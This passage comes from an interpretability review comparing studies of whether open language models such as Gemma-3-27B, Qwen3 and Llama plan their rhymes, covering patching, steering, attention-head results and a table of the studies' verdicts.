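| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

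A probe finds a clear signal at the line break in both Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but replacing the state there barely changes the rhyme. As in the counting experiments, the probe found information that the models don't seem to use.

Ma and Rui leave open what sets Gemma-3-27B apart. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger and shows no handoff. Gemma-3-12B doesn't respond at the line break either, although the smaller Gemma2 9B did in the steering experiments. The separate comma token doesn't explain the difference either, because the smaller Gemma-3 models also have it.

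Five pairs is a small sample. At layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B, the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across the pairs, and the 95% interval for the average is 48% to 78%. The researchers computed this interval by resampling whole pairs, because lines from the same pair aren't independent, but an interval based on five pairs is rough. The difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large for this uncertainty to matter much. It also appeared again when the researchers steered with vectors computed from 100 first lines per rhyme. Steering at the line break then produced the new rhyme in 85–95% of lines in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, and had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

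When the researchers replaced the last word's hidden state in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B with zeros, or with a state from a sentence about the weather, the new rhyme almost never appeared, so general damage to the state is unlikely to explain the change in rhyme.

The design also limits what the experiment can show about planning. Each prompt already contains the first three words of the second line, so a patch couldn't change how the line opens. The researchers counted only the rhymes and did not test whether the words before them led up to the new ending.

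### Five attention heads that copy the rhyme

Only attention can move information from the last word to the line break, so Ma and Rui looked for the heads that do this in Gemma-3-27B. Patching one head at a time in layers 27 to 45 had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how much of their attention at the line break goes to the last word. For the top three, one in layer 30 and two in layer 28, the share is 95–99%.

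The researchers replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads with the same heads' outputs on the other prompt. Patching the top one, two or three heads did almost nothing, but patching the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines. All five are in layers 28 and 30, just before the line break replaces the last word as the place where the rhyme is held.

A stricter method, two-stage path patching, tests one route through the model. For the "fright" prompt, it works as follows:

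1. Run the prompt with only the state at "fright" replaced by the state at "fear", and record what the chosen heads write at the line break.
2. Run the original prompt again, and insert the recorded outputs for those heads at the line break.

In the second run, the state at "fright" is back to normal. If the line now rhymes with "fear", the new rhyme must have travelled through the chosen heads and the line break. With the five heads, it appeared in 57% of lines. Replacing the entire state at the best layer gives 63%, so the heads recover

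57 / 63 ≈ 90%

of the effect. Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did patching MLPs at the line break.

The 90% estimate is imprecise, with an interval that extends past 100%. The rise from 46% to 57% may also be chance. The prompts in a pair differ in only one word, so both methods should give the heads similar outputs. The rate fell with more heads, to 47% for ten and 32% for fifteen. The researchers take this decline as a sign that the five heads are the mechanism, but they don't explain why more heads would interfere.

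The two heads that Maar and colleagues found in Gemma2 9B carry the rhyme to the words of the second line. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B act one step earlier, copying the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the line break. Ma and Rui did not trace how the model retrieves the rhyme from the line break at later tokens, and they suggest further tests of whether it does so in normal use.

### Two copies of the same rhyme

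An experiment by Maar and colleagues suggests that the rhyme is held at both the last word of the first line and the line break after it. They blocked attention in Gemma3 27B to the last word, to the line break, or to both. The model rhymed poorly with both blocked, as expected, but still rhymed well with only one blocked. The regeneration rate, their measure of how well the rest of the line sets up its rhyme, was highest with neither blocked.

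So either copy is enough for a rhyme. This is compatible with the handoff, because the two experiments test different things. Patching the line break gives the model two conflicting rhymes and shows which one it follows. Blocking attention removes one copy and shows whether the model can still rhyme using the other.

The same distinction limits what the negative results show. When a patch at the line break fails to change the rhyme in Llama-3.1-70B, the original rhyme is still available at the last word. The model may not use the line break, or it may use both positions and rely more on the last word. Blocking attention to the last word during the second line would help separate these possibilities.

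### Whether steering the last word changes a plan

If someone edited a prompt so that its first line ended in "pain" instead of "brick", any model that can rhyme would rhyme the next line with "pain", even if it didn't choose that line's last word until it got there. Steering at the first line's last word may do the same thing. It would change the sound the model has to match, before the model has chosen any later word.

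The layers where these interventions work are consistent with this objection. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the last word typically works in the lower layers, where the hidden state contains little beyond the word itself. In one published patching example, Ma and Rui replaced the state at "dark" with the state at "night" after the first layer, which is close to replacing the word in the prompt. The model then wrote "and then she saw a strange and eerie light".

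Steering also changes the words that lead up to the rhyme, as when Gemma2 9B wrote "sun and rain" instead of "every trick". This is good evidence against pure improvisation, but it doesn't show where or when the model selected "rain". A model that prepares its rhymes would also write different middle words if someone edited the prompt to change the word being rhymed with. It could take the rhyme sound from the first line, select "rain" halfway through the second, and then write "sun and". Comparing steered lines with lines written after such an edit would show whether steering does anything more than change the word being rhymed with.

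The other reply is that Gemma2 9B can be steered at the line break, which is harder to explain as an edit to the prompt because the state at the last word stays the same. Maar and colleagues also describe a sparse feature in Gemma2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, it was systematically active at the line break after the first line but not after the second. Both lines end in the same sound, so a feature that only recorded the word just read should be active after both. This feature seems to mark a rhyme that the model still has to produce. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but not at line breaks, which fits the finding that line-break steering fails in that model.

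Even at the line break, the model may represent only a rhyme sound. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B attend to the last word of the first line, so they could be copying only its sound. The best evidence for something more specific is that steering at the line break had some effect on whether Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B ended a line with "night" or "light". The two words rhyme, so a change in rhyme sound can't explain the shift. But the evidence comes from a single test line, and the steering vector may have encoded a topic such as darkness rather than a specific word.

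The objection is therefore right that last-word steering is not evidence of a chosen word. In most open models, it shows only that the model gets the rhyme sound from the last word of the first line. Gemma2 9B and Gemma-3-27B also move the sound forward before the second line begins, and there is slight evidence that the line break influences their choice of word too. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only model in which researchers have identified features for specific candidate words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break and used them to change the line.

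### Comparing the verdicts

The rhyme studies sound more contradictory than their results are:

| Study | Models | Method | Where a change moved the rhyme | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku experiments | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Changing transcoder features | Line break | Plans a word and leads up to it |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Steering with an edited explanation | Line break, the only place they steered | Plans to end on "rabbit" |
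| Nainani and Watts | Gemma-2-2B | Suppressing sparse features | Only the step before the rhyme word | Probably improvised its one couplet |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | Changing transcoder features | End of the first line | Forward planning in the larger models, little backward planning |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B–32B | Steering with average differences | Last word in all; line break mainly in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | Planning in every model |
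| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B–70B | Patching hidden states | Last word in most; line break only in Gemma-3-27B | One model has a planning site at the line break |
| Jacopin | Four open models, 0.6B–2.6B | Changing transcoder features; patching in Gemma 2 2B | Just before the rhyme word, not the line break | No plan found at the line break, but not ruled out |

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Three of the studies found that in Qwen3-14B, a change at the end of the first line changes the rhyme. Maar and colleagues count this as forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen do too, though they require more than forward planning to say that a model plans. Ma and Rui say that such a model merely conditions on the last word. They define a planning site as any position and layer where a patch substantially redirects the rhyme, which would include the last word, but in their conclusions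 they use the term only for the line break.

One result also looked like a replication of the Haiku experiments because of a difference in terms. The first version of *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* reported a "planning site" in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. According to a July 2026 correction, this site was the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyme word, and changing the line break does not affect the rhyme in these models.

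Jacopin later separated the Haiku result into three claims: that an intervention works at only one position, that this position is the line break, and that features for the planned word are active there. Only the first held in the small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the states at the line break differed slightly between poems when the preceding lines ended in different words, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925. The line break therefore contains some trace of the word before it, but patching that trace into another poem did not change the rhyme.

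Other apparent conflicts come from testing different models. Ma and Rui's finding that only Gemma-3-27B uses the line break doesn't contradict the result for Gemma2 9B, which they did not test. Both studies found that the line break matters in Gemma-3-27B and has little effect in the smaller Gemma-3 models.

Findings on steering itself may also conflict. Jacopin repeated the method of Maar and colleagues on three small models. Steering lowered the share of lines that rhymed from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B. The steering vector was also about ten times longer in some models than in others, so multiplying it by the same factor may not give comparable interventions. But Jacopin steered at one fixed layer, four fifths of the way through each network, while Maar and colleagues searched all layers for the best one, so the different results may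 reflect the choice of layer.

The more important factual dispute is whether Qwen-3 models prepare for their rhymes. Maar and colleagues found that they do, but Hanna and Ameisen found no clear sign of it. Both teams asked whether the words before the rhyme lead up to it, so different definitions can't explain the disagreement, but different tests might. Running both tests on the same set of Qwen-3 couplets would show whether the models or the methods account for it.
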